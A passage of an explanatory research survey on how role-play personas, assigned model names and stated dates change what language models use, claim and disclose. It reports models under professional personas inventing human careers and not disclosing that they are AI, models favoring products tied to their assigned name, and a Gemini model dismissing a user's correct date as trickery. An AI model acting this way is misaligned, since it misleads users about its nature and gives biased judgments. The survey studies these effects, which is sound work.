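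When GPT-4o broke the rule about abstaining, it usually did so without revealing the fact. It recognized the limit but failed to abstain on about 570 of the 732 questions, and it chose the true answer on only 60 of those, or 11%. Guessing among the four other options would give 25%. GPT-4o may have been steering away from an answer it knew, or the true answer may be an unattractive guess for Shakespeare, who might suppose that a chess player learned from "a famous author of chess books", one of the false options. We can't tell which, because Han and colleagues report whether GPT-4o knew the fact only for the 60 cases in which it chose the true answer.

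GPT-5.5 showed a different pattern. Once it had recognized that a character couldn't know something, it almost never abstained on questions about other characters, but it recognized the limit and answered anyway on only 4.5% of the questions about modern concepts. Han and colleagues suggest that facts about particular people are harder to suppress. The prompt may also matter, because it told the model to "select the correct answer" as well as to choose what the character would say. A model could treat the question about Beth Harmon as a quiz because it has a correct answer, unlike the question about Shakespeare's smartphone.

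These models answered the awareness and compliance questions in separate runs, so they did not deny knowing Beth Harmon and then name her teacher in the same conversation. When Han and colleagues asked GPT-4o both questions in one conversation, it abstained on 80.6% of the questions about other characters, up from 10.4%. They caution that the model may only have been staying consistent with its earlier "no".

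A longer conversation can also make leaks more common. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied simulated schoolchildren that teachers practice on, each with a profile of set misconceptions. The researchers collected cases in which GPT-5.3-chat had shown knowledge beyond the child's profile, then asked it the teacher's question again. In a subtraction task, the model went beyond the profile again 61.7% of the time when the question stood alone, and 70% to 90% of the time when it followed the earlier conversation. In GPT-5.5, more reasoning slightly increased such errors in conversations. The content of the conversation probably explains the contrast with GPT-4o. GPT-4o's previous turn was a denial, whereas a teacher keeps pushing the child toward the right answer.

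### Secrets in the prompt

A fact the character should not know can also be in the prompt. For example, game software may give a model the full record of a scene and have it speak for a character who witnessed only part of it. Zhang (2026) tests this case in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, named after psychologists' term for the trouble people have setting aside what they know when they reason about someone who knows less. The experiment can show whether a stated limit on the character's knowledge keeps available information out of an answer, but not whether a role blocks retrieval from the weights, because the fact is supplied in the prompt. This setup also lets the experimenter change the fact at will.

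In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. A companion then asks what they said. Every scene has a twin that differs only in the object and the place. Let *I*(own) be 1 if the reply names the object or place from its own scene and 0 otherwise, and let *I*(twin) be the same for the twin's object or place. Zhang's measure, net use, is the average over all replies of

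$$D = I(\text{own}) - I(\text{twin})$$

If the model guesses "the basement" regardless of the scene, the guess counts for the model in one version and against it in the other. Such guesses cancel out, so the result reflects only the model's use of the hidden fact.

Across 11 open-weight models with up to 40 billion parameters, net use was 66.7 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72.2 points for English speech that the scene record listed as inaudible. Gemma-4-31B reported "Some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer" from a conversation its character couldn't hear. Another reply denied understanding the speech but still gave its topic: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though." Failure to recognize that the character couldn't understand the speech explains little of the language result. When Zhang asked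 out of character whether the character could understand it, ten of the 11 models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes, and net use in the scenes with correct answers was still 68.4 points.

The hidden facts also affected what characters did. Zhang had four of the models choose between two places to search. Moving the hidden object from one place to the other made the models choose the new place 49 to 63 percentage points more often.

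Most proprietary models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 had net use of 1 point or less in the main tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed below 6. About 99% of the time, they still reported what their characters were allowed to know, so they weren't simply refusing to answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points for unknown languages, but only 3 when it reasoned at greater length. Reasoning made little difference for most open-weight models.

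Some models that did well with one prompt did worse with another, even though the character's limit was the same. With one set of prompts, Gemma-4-31B never leaked speech its character couldn't hear. When Zhang changed only how the scene record was organized, net use rose to 62 points, and to 96 on a new set of scenes. Qwen3.8-27B went from 9 to 68 points when only the description of the character changed. Swapping four such features together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1. This is interference acting on the limit itself, so passing a test with one prompt is weak evidence that a model will respect the same limit with another.

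Zhang attributes the leakage to fiction, which often tells readers what a character failed to notice or understand, so models learn to continue a scene using all the information in it. In support of this, models that wrote the character's line as the scene's author leaked nearly as much as models that spoke as the character. This fits the idea of a simulator with more knowledge than its characters, although Zhang did not examine training data or activations. The most reliable remedy was to give the model only what the character could perceive, which reduced average net use from 60.7 points to zero, but facts stored in a model's weights are harder to filter out.

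### Questions about events after a character's death

In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) test a case where the model learned the facts in training and the prompt doesn't say which of them the character shouldn't know. They gave four models the roles of 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, then asked who the *n*th US president was or who was president in a given year. The prompt told the model only to play the role and output the answer. Without a role, all four models answered every question correctly.

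When the question concerned a time after the character's death, Llama-3.1-8B abstained 18.7% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6%. Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4.1-nano abstained less than 3% of the time. Models often gave an answer even when they abstained, and Llama answered 93.8% of these questions. A model playing Marie Curie, who died in 1934, replied that she didn't know who the 46th president was, then added, "Let me ask my husband. Oh, he told me it's Joe Biden."

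Bai and colleagues acknowledge that answering is a reasonable way to play the part, since a user may want a Marie Curie who can discuss the present. The low abstention rates therefore show that a name alone rarely limits the knowledge a model uses, though the models may still be able to keep to a limit. When the prompt gave the year of death and told the model to compare it with the year of the event, Llama's abstention rate rose to 94.2% and Gemma's rose from 0.7% to 68.0%.

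The role also made some answers wrong. When the models did not abstain, their accuracy fell from 100% to about 92% in Llama, Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano, but hardly changed in Claude. The stricter prompt lowered it further, to 85.5% in Llama and 83.9% in Gemma. On yes-or-no questions about whether an artwork came out in a certain year, playing a role reduced Llama's accuracy from 85.0% to 38.6% and Gemma's from 93.0% to 81.8%.

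Bai and colleagues attribute these losses to a shift in how the network represents time. They trained a simple regression to read the year from the model's activations as it processed questions about presidents. When the model was given a role, the regression's typical error grew from 2.6 to 10.8 years in Llama and from 2.2 to 5.4 in Gemma, while the order of events stayed nearly intact. If the role shifts dates inside the network before the model answers, acting doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy. The role would then be a partial access gate, making dates less reliable without removing them.

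The artwork results don't fit this explanation well, because the regression's typical error in Llama grew only from 7.3 to 7.7 years, which seems far too little to cause a fall of 46 points. Llama's 38.6% is also below the 50% expected from random guessing. A character who died in 1934 might answer "no" when a user asks whether a song came out in 1994, because the character has no reason to think it did. The scoring would count that as a wrong answer, not an abstention, so ordinary role-play could account for much of the drop.

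A shifted sense of the date can't account for all the losses, because accuracy on the presidents also fell when the models played six living public figures. Interference may explain that drop, and Bai and colleagues had no control prompt of equal length to rule it out. Their project page, *concept incongruence*, also reports that role-play lowered Gemma's score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, by more than 10 points, a drop that a shifted date is unlikely to have caused.

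### What a convincing denial leaves open

Together, these leaks show that a role's limits often fail to stop a model from using a fact, even when the model can state those limits. But a model that successfully plays a character who does not know a fact may still have access to that fact. GPT-6 Sol almost never revealed the foreign speech in Zhang's scenes, yet when Zhang asked it to translate the same sentences, it got the hidden details right 97.9% of the time.

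Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, tested whether a model that denies knowing a fact still shows signs of knowing it. They paired each of several obscure real products, ingredients and organizations with an invented one that had a similar name, such as psyllium husk and "Psyllyer humb". The prompt described a person with little knowledge of the field and stated that this person had never heard of the item. They asked two models 96 questions each about whether the person knew the real item, and neither model ever said yes. These answers alone would suggest that the role had worked perfectly.

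In a separate experiment, five models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families rated the items on a seven-point scale under the same instruction. On average, they rated real items with a good record 0.32 points above their twins. Real names may sound more familiar than invented ones, which would raise ratings without any knowledge of the item. But when the question was about safety, the models rated household chemicals with a bad record almost 0.6 points below their twins, which is harder to explain by familiarity.

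Lee and colleagues caution that the names may carry clues. With no persona, the models rated the invented twins of good items above the invented twins of bad ones. The effect is also small compared with the gap of at least 2.8 points between average ratings of good and bad items when the models played experts who were free to use what they knew. The instruction probably suppressed most of the influence of the stored facts, but the models' complete denials of knowledge gave no sign of the influence that remained.

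Models that aren't playing a role can also decline to answer questions they could work out. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added the option "Unknown" to true-or-false logic problems, and the accuracy of three models fell by about 20 points on average. When the option was removed, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had marked "Unknown", compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the third option was a meaningless word, "Cerulean", the models still chose it on many of the same problems. The extra option had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions, so it probably doesn't explain the abstentions in CHARM.

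A better comparison would use a model that really lacks the fact. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes several models trained only on old text. One of the largest, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text published before 1930. Researchers could put the same indirect questions to Talkie and to a modern model playing someone from 1929. If the role cut off the modern model's access to later facts, its choices should show no more sign of them than Talkie's do, though differences in the models' size and training could also affect the results.

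## The model's name and whether it is told it is an AI

Companies often begin a chatbot's system prompt by telling it which model it is, and a researcher can replace that name with a rival's. Unlike the role of Shakespeare or a weak student, the name can be true, and a false name gives little indication of which facts the model should lack. Experiments with such cues mostly measure preferences and self-descriptions, so they show much more about what a model claims than about what it recalls.

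### Preferences that follow the assigned name

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, 2025) gave chatbots a list of 16 words, such as "love", "peace", "agony" and "failure", and asked them to write one of two model names after each. On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 paired their own name with good words and a rival's with bad ones 87% to 98% of the time. When the researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o through the programming interface, which has no company system prompt, the figure fell to about 52%, close to chance.

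The researchers suspected that GPT-4o did not know which model it was. When asked "Which version of Claude are you?", both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that they were Claude 2.0, though the question implies that they are Claude. The researchers then added one line to the prompt, such as "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI", or a similar line naming a rival model. The table shows how often the models' pairings favored their true name.

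| Model and comparison | Told its true name | Told the rival's name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT over Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, GPT over Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini over GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini over Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% |

The preference followed the assigned name in three of the four comparisons and disappeared in the other. It also appeared when the researchers told the models that they were Kingo, an invented model from an invented company, so it doesn't depend on stored facts about the product. The mention of a name doesn't explain it, because telling a model "You are not ChatGPT" often strengthened the preference for the other model.

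Existing associations still affected the answers. Gemini preferred Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, in 97% of pairings under its own name and 96% when told it was Claude. Lehr and colleagues suggest that Pichai's greater fame kept the preference stable.

The models also rated job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot. They favored the option aligned with their assigned name in 20 of 24 tests. For example, GPT-4o rated the medical chatbot's safety on a seven-point scale. Under the name ChatGPT, it gave 4.77 to a version powered by GPT and 4.61 to one powered by Gemini. Under the name Gemini, it gave the GPT version 4.57 and the Gemini version 5.12.

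Lehr and colleagues argue that this bias is more than role-play, because it hardly changed when they told the models to be neutral and unbiased. But a model can play a ChatGPT that considers itself neutral and still favors ChatGPT. They also found that models with no assigned name paired "me" with good words, which they take as further evidence against role-play. However, if the default Assistant is itself a character, as the persona selection model holds, leaving out a name doesn't remove the role.

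All these tasks measure association and evaluation, not factual recall. The invented products have no true safety rating, so a changed rating can't show that the model lost or gained access to a fact.

### Habits that survive a new name

A model given a new name keeps many of its other habits. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models for one-word answers to prompts like "Name a smell" and recorded how often each model gave each answer. Models tend to repeat their unusual answers, such as "petrichor" when most models answer "lavender". Using these records, Parikh could identify a model from one answer to each of 40 questions 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance.

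Parikh then gave 14 of the models a system prompt. Identification from two answers to each of 31 questions was 98% accurate without a system prompt, 89% with "You are a helpful assistant." and 86% with "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." The generic prompt caused most of the drop, which looks more like interference from having a system prompt than an effect of the name Ava. These questions have no right answers. Parikh also did not assign a rival's name, so we can't tell whether a GPT model told that it is Gemini would choose Gemini's favorite words.

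### Where a neurosurgeon says its knowledge came from

Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested how a role changes what a model says about its own knowledge. Sixteen open-weight models answered four questions in a fixed order, beginning with "How did you acquire your knowledge and expertise?" The other three were about the origin of the model's reasoning, the limits of its knowledge, and how it knew that its explanations of itself were accurate. Each model had 50 conversations under each of six system prompts, which produced 19,200 answers. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the sixteen, judged whether each answer, including its own, acknowledged being an AI, either directly or by mentioning something like training data.

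| System prompt | First question | Fourth question | All four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Financial advisor | 35.4% | 80.0% | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 0.6% | 56.3% | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 1.2% | 42.7% | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 3.8% | 36.8% | 24.0% |

When prompted to act as a neurosurgeon, one model claimed that its knowledge came from medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations, although its weights and training had not changed. The prompt partly dictated this answer, since it mentions "25 years of experience at top medical centers". The financial advisor prompt says only that the advisor has helped hundreds of clients, so the higher rate of disclosing being an AI under that prompt may reflect the less detailed biography more than the profession.

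The neurosurgeon's disclosure rate rose by 22.5 percentage points between the first and second questions, so in at least that share of conversations, a model that had left out its AI status acknowledged it one question later, under the same system prompt. The role had not made that fact unavailable in those conversations, which is consistent with an expression gate. Either explanation could account for the conversations in which the model never acknowledged being an AI.

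In a separate experiment with 12,800 answers, Diep varied the neurosurgeon prompt. With the original wording, models disclosed that they were AIs in 22.7% of answers. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised this only to 26.2%, while "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. That sentence implies that the model has a true nature to reveal but doesn't say what it is, so the model still had to supply that fact while playing the surgeon. The effect ranged from a fall of 8 points in one model to a rise of 89.5 in another.

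Changing "You are" to "You are roleplaying as" lowered disclosure to 12.4%. If the models had failed to disclose that they were AIs because the prompt misled them about what they were, this more accurate wording should have raised disclosure. They may instead have treated it as a clearer request to stay in character.

These figures come from a September 2026 revision. Diep had found that the judge was reading two models' private reasoning along with their answers, so Diep collected new answers from both for the permission experiment. Without those two models, permission still raised disclosure from 23.1% to 63.8%. The judge agreed with Diep's labels on 94.9% of 177 sampled answers. An answer without disclosure could simply be vague, so the low rates don't mean that every other answer invented a career. Diep also didn't test whether the surgeon's medical knowledge was better or worse, as studies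 of expert roles do.

### Why self-descriptions are weak evidence

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) starts from a general observation about chatbots. They usually say no when asked whether they are conscious, may say yes when told to ignore their guidelines, and often describe a human day when asked to write a diary. To trace where such statements come from, Šekrst took measurements on two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers published their training data and intermediate versions.

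The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the much smaller set of dialogues used in post-training. When asked for its diary, one post-trained model described a typical human day. When asked to write as a fictional AI, it produced AI-style entries in 12 of 25 attempts, so it could write in this style but didn't by default. The strongest influence on self-description was the hidden formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak. Without it, the post-trained models largely behaved like base models again. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so formatting may matter less in current models.

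Šekrst argues that a model's statement about an internal state is evidence of that state only if the statement is about the model making it and the state helped cause it. No model in the study met both conditions, which undermines trained denials of consciousness as much as trained claims of it. The same standard applies when a model says it doesn't know a fact. The statement is informative only if missing knowledge helped cause it, and an instruction to play a naturalist in 1882 would produce the same words even if the model knew the fact.

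Other kinds of self-report have similar problems. *STEMMA* (2026) reports that adversarial prompts about identity led some models to name the wrong maker, and most of those models named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares questions about how "you" would behave with the same questions in a generic form. Answers to the two versions predicted the models' actual behavior equally well. About three-quarters of the answers to the "you" questions were exactly zero, compared with about half for the generic versions, so the models seemed to be stating a policy more than estimating how often they would do something.

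The role a model plays changes which texts it says it wrote. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama-3.1-70B summarize news articles in 22 roles, then asked it in various roles whether it had written each summary. As the default Assistant, it gave a probability of 0.89 that it had written the librarian's summaries and 0.05 that it had written the pirate's, although the same weights had produced both. It was most likely to claim each role's summaries when playing that role, so "you" in such a question apparently refers to the character.

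The default Assistant may still influence those answers. For distinctive roles such as the pirate, G. could best predict whether the model would claim to have written a text by comparing how uncertain it was about each next word in that role and as the Assistant. Its answer may depend on whether the text suits the role better than it suits the Assistant, though this evidence is only correlational.

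### When the model behind the name changes

A model's self-report can also correlate with its other answers without affecting them. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, had several chatbots rate the same policies twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, and asked the Claude models each day for their knowledge cutoff. Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026, but on six days it gave the end of August.

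The model's judgments changed on the same six days. Its comments averaged 82.5 characters instead of 71.0, its ratings of hypothetical reforms fell from 3.67 to 3.41 on a five-point scale, and it rated the reforms as less contested. On one day in the middle of this period, it reported January again, and the length of its comments returned to its usual level, as did its ratings of how contested the reforms were.

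Vasilyev suspects that the company was serving a different model or configuration under the same name on those days, which would explain both the later reported cutoff and the different policy ratings without either causing the other. An unchanged reported cutoff doesn't rule out such a change. On five days in September, Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral ratings while still reporting its usual cutoff.

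Parikh found a clearer case of substitution among 96 services offering open-weight models. One sold as Llama 4 Maverick was running Gemma 4. It gave its name as Gemma 4, and the number of tokens it billed also matched Gemma 4. The self-report was correct, but it took other evidence to establish that.

### The missing test of factual accuracy

No published experiment seems to have tested whether replacing a model's name with a rival's changes its accuracy on factual questions or benchmarks. The closest is the study of 162 roles by Zheng and colleagues, which included "chatbot", "AI language model" and "Medical Diagnostic AI". Like the other roles, these did not significantly improve on a prompt without a role. As a group, the AI roles did slightly worse than roles from work and school, such as "mentor" and "professor". Telling a model it is an AI therefore doesn't seem to help it use more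 of its knowledge, but none of these roles named a real model.

A direct test would use open-weight models on the researcher's own computers, so that no company could change the model or add hidden text. Parikh found that a one-line question was billed as 1,247 input tokens on Grok 4.7 and 12 on GPT-4o, so a condition with "no system prompt" can still contain a long one. The researcher would first confirm that the model had stored each fact, then ask it the same questions under its true name, a rival's name and an invented name, keeping the rest of the prompt unchanged. The invented name would show how much any unfamiliar name reduces accuracy.

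To check for imitation of the rival, the researcher would also test the rival itself and divide the questions into those it gets wrong (*W*) and those it gets right (*R*). Let *A* be the tested model's accuracy on one of these groups under a given name. Then

$$D = \big[A_W(\text{rival}) - A_W(\text{invented})\big] - \big[A_R(\text{rival}) - A_R(\text{invented})\big]$$

*D* is about zero if the rival's name lowers accuracy equally on both groups, and negative if the model reproduces the rival's gaps in knowledge. *D* could also be negative because the questions the rival misses are harder in general and a distracting name lowers accuracy more on hard questions. Testing a second rival with different gaps would help separate these explanations, because a model that reproduces gaps should make different errors under the second name.

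A model can imitate a rival's knowledge gaps only if it has some information about them. It may know only that the rival is older or weaker, in which case the name would have the same effect as telling the model to play a weak student. An older model's name also suggests an earlier knowledge cutoff, so the test questions should cover only facts from before both models' cutoffs. The researcher should count refusals separately, since a name might make a model decline to answer more often without making its answers less accurate.

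The test would need many questions. If changing the name switched 5% of answers between right and wrong, the standard error of the overall change in accuracy would be about 0.5 percentage points with 2,000 questions. Zheng and colleagues found an advantage of 0.4 points for roles from the question's own field, and detecting an effect of that size would take about 12,500 questions. Even a clear loss of accuracy would not show which of the two gates caused it.

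## The date the model is told it is

A language model has no clock, and its weights stay fixed after training, though it may be used for months or years. It can infer the current date only from its training text, which ends around its knowledge cutoff, or from its context, which includes the prompt and anything a search engine or calendar tool returns.

Chatbot software often puts today's date in the system prompt, where users don't see it. It does this through a chat template, the code that arranges a conversation into the text a model reads. Llama-3.2-3B's template, for example, prints a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 and, directly below it, the current date (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026, *The Date You Didn't Set*). Companies can also add a date on their own servers. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 could give today's date even when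 the part of the prompt that users control didn't contain it. Developers may not know whether a company does this. One developer asked on Google's developer forum whether an application had to send the date with every request (*Does the Gemini API natively know the current date*).

How a date should affect an answer depends on the question. Let *F*(*q*, *t*) be the correct answer to question *q* at time *t*.

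- A date can set the present. After "Today is December 5, 2026", the question "Who is the US president?" asks for *F*(*q*, *n*), where *n* is the stated date.
- A date can restrict the question. "Who was president as of January 2020?" asks for *F*(*q*, *s*), where *s* is January 2020, whatever today's date is.
- A date can be irrelevant. The answer to "What is 7 × 8?" is the same at every *t*, so the date should make no difference, although Zahran and colleagues found that irrelevant dates do switch some answers between right and wrong.

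### Two measures of the current year

Even without a date in its prompt, a model treats some years as past and others as still to come. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this in two ways. The associative current year comes from verb tense. The researchers gave a model the words "In *y* there" for each year *y* and recorded the probability *p*ᵧ of each possible next word. The associative current year is the first year for which past-tense verbs are less likely than present and future ones:

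$$\min\{\,y : p_y(\text{was}) + p_y(\text{were}) < p_y(\text{is}) + p_y(\text{are}) + p_y(\text{will})\,\}$$

For example, suppose a model gives the past forms a total probability of 70% after "In 2022 there", and the present and future forms 25%. After "In 2023 there", the figures are 40% and 55%. If the past forms are also more likely for every earlier year, the model's associative current year is 2023. Present and future forms are counted together because the present tense can also describe a future event, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled".

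The declarative current year is the year the model states as the current one. Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged the model's answers to ten prompts, some of which asked for the year directly, while others requested, for example, a story that starts with the current year.

In 13 base models, the associative year differed from the pretraining cutoff by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for an older method that looks for the period whose text a model predicts best. The associative year was too early in eight models and too late in one. This may be because people keep writing about a year long after it ends, so text about the last months before a cutoff makes up little of the training data.

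The measure also follows the training text closely. The developers of OLMo 2, a family of open models, pretrained it in two stages on different collections of text. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each tense followed "In *y* there" in samples of both collections. The counts alone implied a current year of 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. The associative year of the smaller, 1-billion-parameter model moved from 2021 to 2023.

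The declarative year comes from later training. After pretraining, the smaller model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten prompts. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example requests and replies, it answered 2023 every time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning without any example that contained a number of 1000 or more. The model's answers were still consistent, but the year was now 2021. When they instead added 200 to the years in the examples, the model answered 2223. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model to answer consistently, and the years in the examples largely determined which year it gave.

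### Changing the year

A system prompt can change the year a model states. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller OLMo 2 model with the system prompt "The current year is 2023", then replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the new year exactly in 94.6% of cases. A version whose fine-tuning included no such prompt did so in 50.7%.

The associative year matched the year in the prompt for only about six of the 351 years (1.7%). It always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so those matches were all for years close to where it had started. When told that it was 1988, for instance, the model answered that it was 1988, but its associative year was 2022. It still gave "were" a higher probability than "will" after "In 1990 there", although 1990 would have been in the future.

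The researchers also tried changing the weights, both by fine-tuning on examples with shifted years and by weight editing, which alters selected weights to replace a particular association. They edited the stated year and the link between years and tenses separately. Each cell in the table gives the declarative year followed by the associative year.

| Target year | System prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit to the stated year | Edit to the tenses |
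|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Fine-tuning moved the associative year partway toward targets in the next few decades, but not toward 1988 or 2223. Each edit changed the measure it targeted and barely changed the other.

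A model can choose a tense without representing the present. In its training text, 1990 almost always appears with "were", so it can recall the tense as if it were a fact about 1990. Telling the model that the year is 1988 doesn't change that association. Experiments on the network's internals support this explanation. The tense depends on processing at the position of the year being described, much as in factual recall, while the stated current year doesn't affect the tense through any consistent path in the network.

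A habit of tense is a narrow test of whether a model uses the date, because a model that keeps the habit could still use the date in other ways. The experiments on weights were also limited to the 1-billion-parameter model. With other models, a system prompt gave more varied results. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the year given in the prompt, and its associative year matched that year in 53.3% of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, the associative year matched the prompt's year more often (39.9%) than the stated year did (23.1%).

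### Knowing the new map and answering from the old one

The date a model treats as the present matters more for facts that change. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) studies a case in which thousands of facts changed on one day. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged 52 of its 63 provinces into 23 larger ones and left the other 11 as they were. For example, the province of Bình Dương became part of Ho Chi Minh City. The country also abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards, the smallest units, with 3,321. Official tables give the right answer for every place, and places whose province kept its name serve as controls.

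Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models in Vietnamese. The main question gave a ward's old address and asked which province the ward was in. One version had no cue, one included "As of" and a month later than the 2025 reform, and one included "After the 2025 reorganization of administrative units". Some of the wards were in provinces that had merged into one with a different name. Phan and Nguyen counted a model as knowing the reform if it gave only the new province for at least half of these wards when the question named the reform. Twenty models met this criterion.

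Without a cue, 14 of those 20 models named only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. When the question mentioned the reform, eight of the 20 named only the new province every time, and six did so when the question gave only a date. These models had stored the new map but didn't use it by default. A researcher who asked only the question without a cue would conclude that most of them had never learned of the reform.

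Naming the reform can also reveal part of the answer. Three models that failed the knowledge test rose from 0% to between 19% and 43% when the question mentioned a reorganization, probably because they guessed which neighbor a province had joined. The same models stayed at 8% or below when they were given a date instead, with no mention of a change. The gain from a date is therefore better evidence of stored knowledge.

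The old address may prompt an outdated answer, since it names a district that no longer exists. To check this, Phan and Nguyen asked about wards by their new names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then put the new province first 85% to 93% of the time, so the province they give by default depends on how the question describes the place. A DeepSeek model still gave the old province for 82% of the new names that had also existed before the reform.

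Some of the date's effect came from the presence of a prefix rather than its meaning. When the question named the old province, adding a prefix with no content raised how often Opus 5.5 put the new province first from 65% to 92%. When the question didn't name the old province, such a prefix raised the share of answers giving only the new province by at most 5 percentage points, so the much larger gains from a date must come mainly from its meaning.

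Fable 5.1 gave only the new province in 2% of its answers to the plain question but mentioned it in 86%, usually after the old one, so it had clearly retrieved the new fact. When a model gives only the old province, it is harder to tell whether it retrieved both and chose one or retrieved only the old one. Phan and Nguyen suggest that there may be more old text than new about the provinces, though they did not measure training data.

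### A date in the system prompt and a date in the question

If a model answers from the old map because it doesn't know today's date, supplying the date should fix the problem. Phan and Nguyen tested this after seeing their main results, and ran most of the tests only once. They used 80 wards and left the old province out of the question, so the model couldn't copy it.

When the system prompt gave no date, the models answered with only the old province 78% to 100% of the time. When it included "Today is" and the date, 68% to 100% of answers were still outdated in ten of 12 models that answered without first writing out intermediate steps. Putting "As of" and the date in the question reduced outdated answers more in all eight models tested both ways. Compared with the system prompt date, it lowered the outdated share by 74 percentage points in GPT-6 but by only 8 in Tencent's HY4, where the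 difference could be due to chance.

These two treatments differ in both wording and position, so Phan and Nguyen also tried the other two combinations. Their results show that position matters apart from wording. Moving the "Today is" sentence into the question helped six of the eight models, by 14 to 76 points. Putting the "As of" instruction in the system prompt helped only three and made GPT-5.6-Terra worse by 12 points.

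Reasoning helped most when the date was in the question. Seven of eight models then never gave only the old province when they reasoned. With today's date in the system prompt, GPT-6 and Kimi K3 still gave outdated answers 70% to 78% of the time, even with reasoning. When a tool returned the date, models without reasoning still gave only the old province in 69% to 99% of answers.

Knowing the date can make little difference to a model's answers. When Phan and Nguyen checked GPT-5.5 seven times, it stated the current date correctly each time. They had not supplied the date, so the provider of the service they used had probably added it to the prompt. Yet when they asked about old addresses without a cue, the model gave only the old province every time.

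Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt may set the present, while one in the question limits the question to that time. If so, a model given the date in the system prompt must also infer that the fact it would normally give may have expired, whereas with an "As of" question the model is asked directly for the fact at that time. This resembles the gap between the two measures of the current year, because in both cases a model can state a date that has little effect on its other output. However, no one has measured the associative year of the models used in the Vietnamese test.

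A date outside the question can still have a large effect. Muse-Glimmer-30B's chat template states the model's knowledge cutoff and today's date. The model gave only the new province for 55% of the old addresses with this text, and for 9% without it. With a date from before the reform, it gave only the old province in 99% of answers. If the developers trained the model with the same text, this would fit the OLMo 2 result, where training with a dated system prompt nearly doubled how often OLMo 2 stated the right year.

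Phan and Nguyen also told 16 models in the system prompt that today was January 1, 2025, before the reform. All 16 gave only the old province for 80% to 100% of the old addresses, which is correct for that date. But 12 of them had done so at least 89% of the time with no date, so their results show almost nothing about the date's effect. Opus 5.5's share rose from 6% with no date to at least 80% with the earlier date, so an earlier date can make a model stop giving a newer fact. This doesn't establish whether a pretended cutoff can keep later knowledge out of an answer altogether.

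Telling the model a date also caused new errors in some models. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 became 18 to 21 points less accurate on wards whose province had kept its name, because they placed some of these wards in a neighboring province. Both models seem to have treated the date as a sign that the answer had changed.

### Doubting the correct date

Models sometimes reject a correct date. Most documented cases are individual reports about Google's Gemini models, so they show that this happens but not how often. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a forum post from April 2025, quotes the model's reasoning, which described dates in 2025 as "far in the future" and attributed them to the user's system clock. When the user questioned this, the model's reply included an apology but then placed April 3, 2025 about a year in the future.

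Gemini 3 had similar trouble that November. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, it accused the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery when he told it the year, and accepted the date only once it had access to current information. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025), a newsletter writer describes asking the model to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI. The system prompt gave the correct date, November 18, 2025, but the model's reasoning treated that date as the future and the newsletter as fiction.

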